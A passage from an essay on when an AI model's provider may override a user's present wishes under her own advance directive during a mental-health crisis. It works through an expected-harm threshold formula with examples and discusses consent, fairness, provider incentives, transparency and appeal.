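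The safest course is to look at the independent signals first and act only if they would be enough without the request. Gergel suggests that people might list a sudden reluctance to take their usual treatment among their personal signs of illness. That seems acceptable if the person chose the sign herself, if other signs must appear with it, and if it leads to somebody checking on her. If reluctance alone were enough to override her, she could never revoke the document she had signed.

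### How sure the assistant has to be

An assistant that waited for certainty would never act, so its provider needs to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Schelling discusses a person who wants to die at night and to live by day, and says that anyone looking for the authentic self has to weigh two errors by how likely each is and how bad it would be. The provider can weigh them with a short formula that doctors also use to decide when to treat before a diagnosis is certain.

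Let p be the probability that the user is in the target state. Let H be the harm that a step averts if she is, and C the harm that the step does if she isn't. On average, the step averts pH and costs (1 − p)C. It does more good than harm when pH > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C/(C + H).

The table applies this to two steps, with invented values for C and H. The last two columns use the base-rate example, in which a detector's flags were right 12 per cent of the time among all users and 83 per cent of the time among people who had enrolled because of past episodes.

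| Step | C | H | Act if p is above | All users (12%) | Enrolled users (83%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short pause with a question | 1 | 20 | about 5% | Act | Act |
| A notice to a contact | 10 | 50 | about 17% | Don't act | Act |

For every 100 flagged people in the whole population, a pause averts 20 units of harm for each of 12 people, or 240 in total, and causes one unit for each of the other 88. A notice averts 600 units but causes 880, because so many families receive an alarming message about someone who is fine. For every 100 flagged people who had enrolled, a notice averts 4,150 units and causes 170.

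H is the harm that the step prevents, which may be much less than the harm of the crisis. If only half of all contacts read the message in time, H for a notice falls from 50 to 25, and p has to exceed 29 per cent. If a provider's hotline banner helps one person in fifty but the provider sets H to the full harm of a suicide, it will interrupt far too many people.

A step can also pass its own threshold and still be the wrong choice. If the probability that the woman is ill is 20 per cent, a notice does 10 − 8 = 2 units more good than harm, but a pause does 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 units more. Moving from a pause to a notice averts 30 more units of harm if she is ill and causes nine more if she isn't, so the notice is better only when the probability is above 9/(9 + 30), or about 23 per cent.

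Starting with the pause also lets the provider check again. Suppose that after the pause, nine of the 12 flagged people in crisis still show signs of it, and so do eight of the 88 others. Nine of the 17 people still flagged, or 53 per cent, are then in crisis, which is more than enough for a notice. But the other three people in crisis get only the pause.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula takes no account of rights. If H is 1,000 and C is 10, the threshold drops to about 1 per cent, and the provider would overrule roughly 99 people who are well to protect one who isn't. Few people would let a hospital detain them on those odds. A large H doesn't replace the user's consent, so the formula is better suited to choosing among steps that the user accepted in advance, or that anybody might take towards a stranger, such as asking how they are.

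It can also treat people unequally. Because enrolment raises p, an assistant that follows the formula will be quicker to interrupt a woman who has disclosed her bipolar disorder than a neighbour who writes the same messages at the same hour. Article 12 was meant to end this kind of difference. Her consent is a fair answer to this objection only if she knew that the provider would use her disclosure this way.

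C includes the harm a mistake does to one person on one night, but leaves out the trust lost when others hear about it. Some users will then stop telling the assistant how they feel, as happens with secret notices.

A provider can truthfully say that it weighs benefits against harms and still choose values that suit its own interests. A company that earns money from use loses revenue when it pauses a session, but it doesn't bear the user's lost savings. If it sets H for a pause at 2 instead of 20, the threshold rises from about 5 to 33 per cent, and most pauses disappear. A company that fears lawsuits might instead set H at 200, which lowers the threshold to 0.5 per cent, so the assistant will interrupt almost anyone who mentions a bad week.

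People who enrol could set the balance without algebra if the provider asked how many needless interruptions they would accept for each episode the assistant catches. An answer of ten means that H is ten times C, so the assistant should act when p is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. An answer of two would give a threshold of 33 per cent. People could give a different answer for a notice to their sister than for a pause.

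### What the assistant owes the user when it acts

If the assistant goes against what the woman now wants, it should tell her. Deliberately writing a dull pitch or pretending that a server is down might get her through the night without a quarrel, but she couldn't object to something she didn't know about. Once she found out, she would have good reason to distrust everything else the assistant told her, including its advice about sleep.

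It should also give her its reasons: the rule she wrote in March and the five nights she has been writing until four. If it has misread the signs because she is travelling in Singapore, she can say so. If the reasons come from a detector that covers everybody, the provider could name the kind of sign but not the exact threshold that sets off the check, so that people don't learn to stay just below it.

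The assistant should take the smallest step that is likely to work. It can decline to write the pitch, save her notes until the morning, and help with everything else. It will also have to interpret her rule, since "business ideas" might or might not include a tax return. Barzun (2023), in *Alzheimer’s, Advance Directives, and Interpretive Authority*, argues that when a directive is vague, the person who speaks for the patient may make a fresh judgement of her life as a whole. A relative who has known her for forty years can make that judgement, but an assistant can't, so it should read a vague rule narrowly and ask her to clarify it when she is well.

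A user whose check overrides what she now says needs somebody to appeal to other than the model she is arguing with. Schelling imagines contracts that would let an institution hold a man until he had gone thirty days without smoking. If he screamed to be let out, somebody would have to find out why, and could keep him there only if the reason was cigarettes. Gergel and Owen would have tribunals or courts oversee compulsory treatment under a directive, and would let patients appeal if clinicians failed to follow the directive.

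An investor pitch doesn't need a tribunal. A human reviewer who answers by the next afternoon, or a sister who can confirm that the woman is in Singapore, would probably be enough. But a notice to a contact can't be unsent, so the review has to be quick and happen before the notice goes out.

Once she has slept normally for a couple of weeks, the provider should show her what it did and ask whether she wants the same thing next time. It should also ask the people it interrupted by mistake, and count those who closed their accounts, or it will hear mostly from satisfied users. If she was well all along, it should delete the flag so that a busy week in Singapore doesn't make another false alarm more likely.
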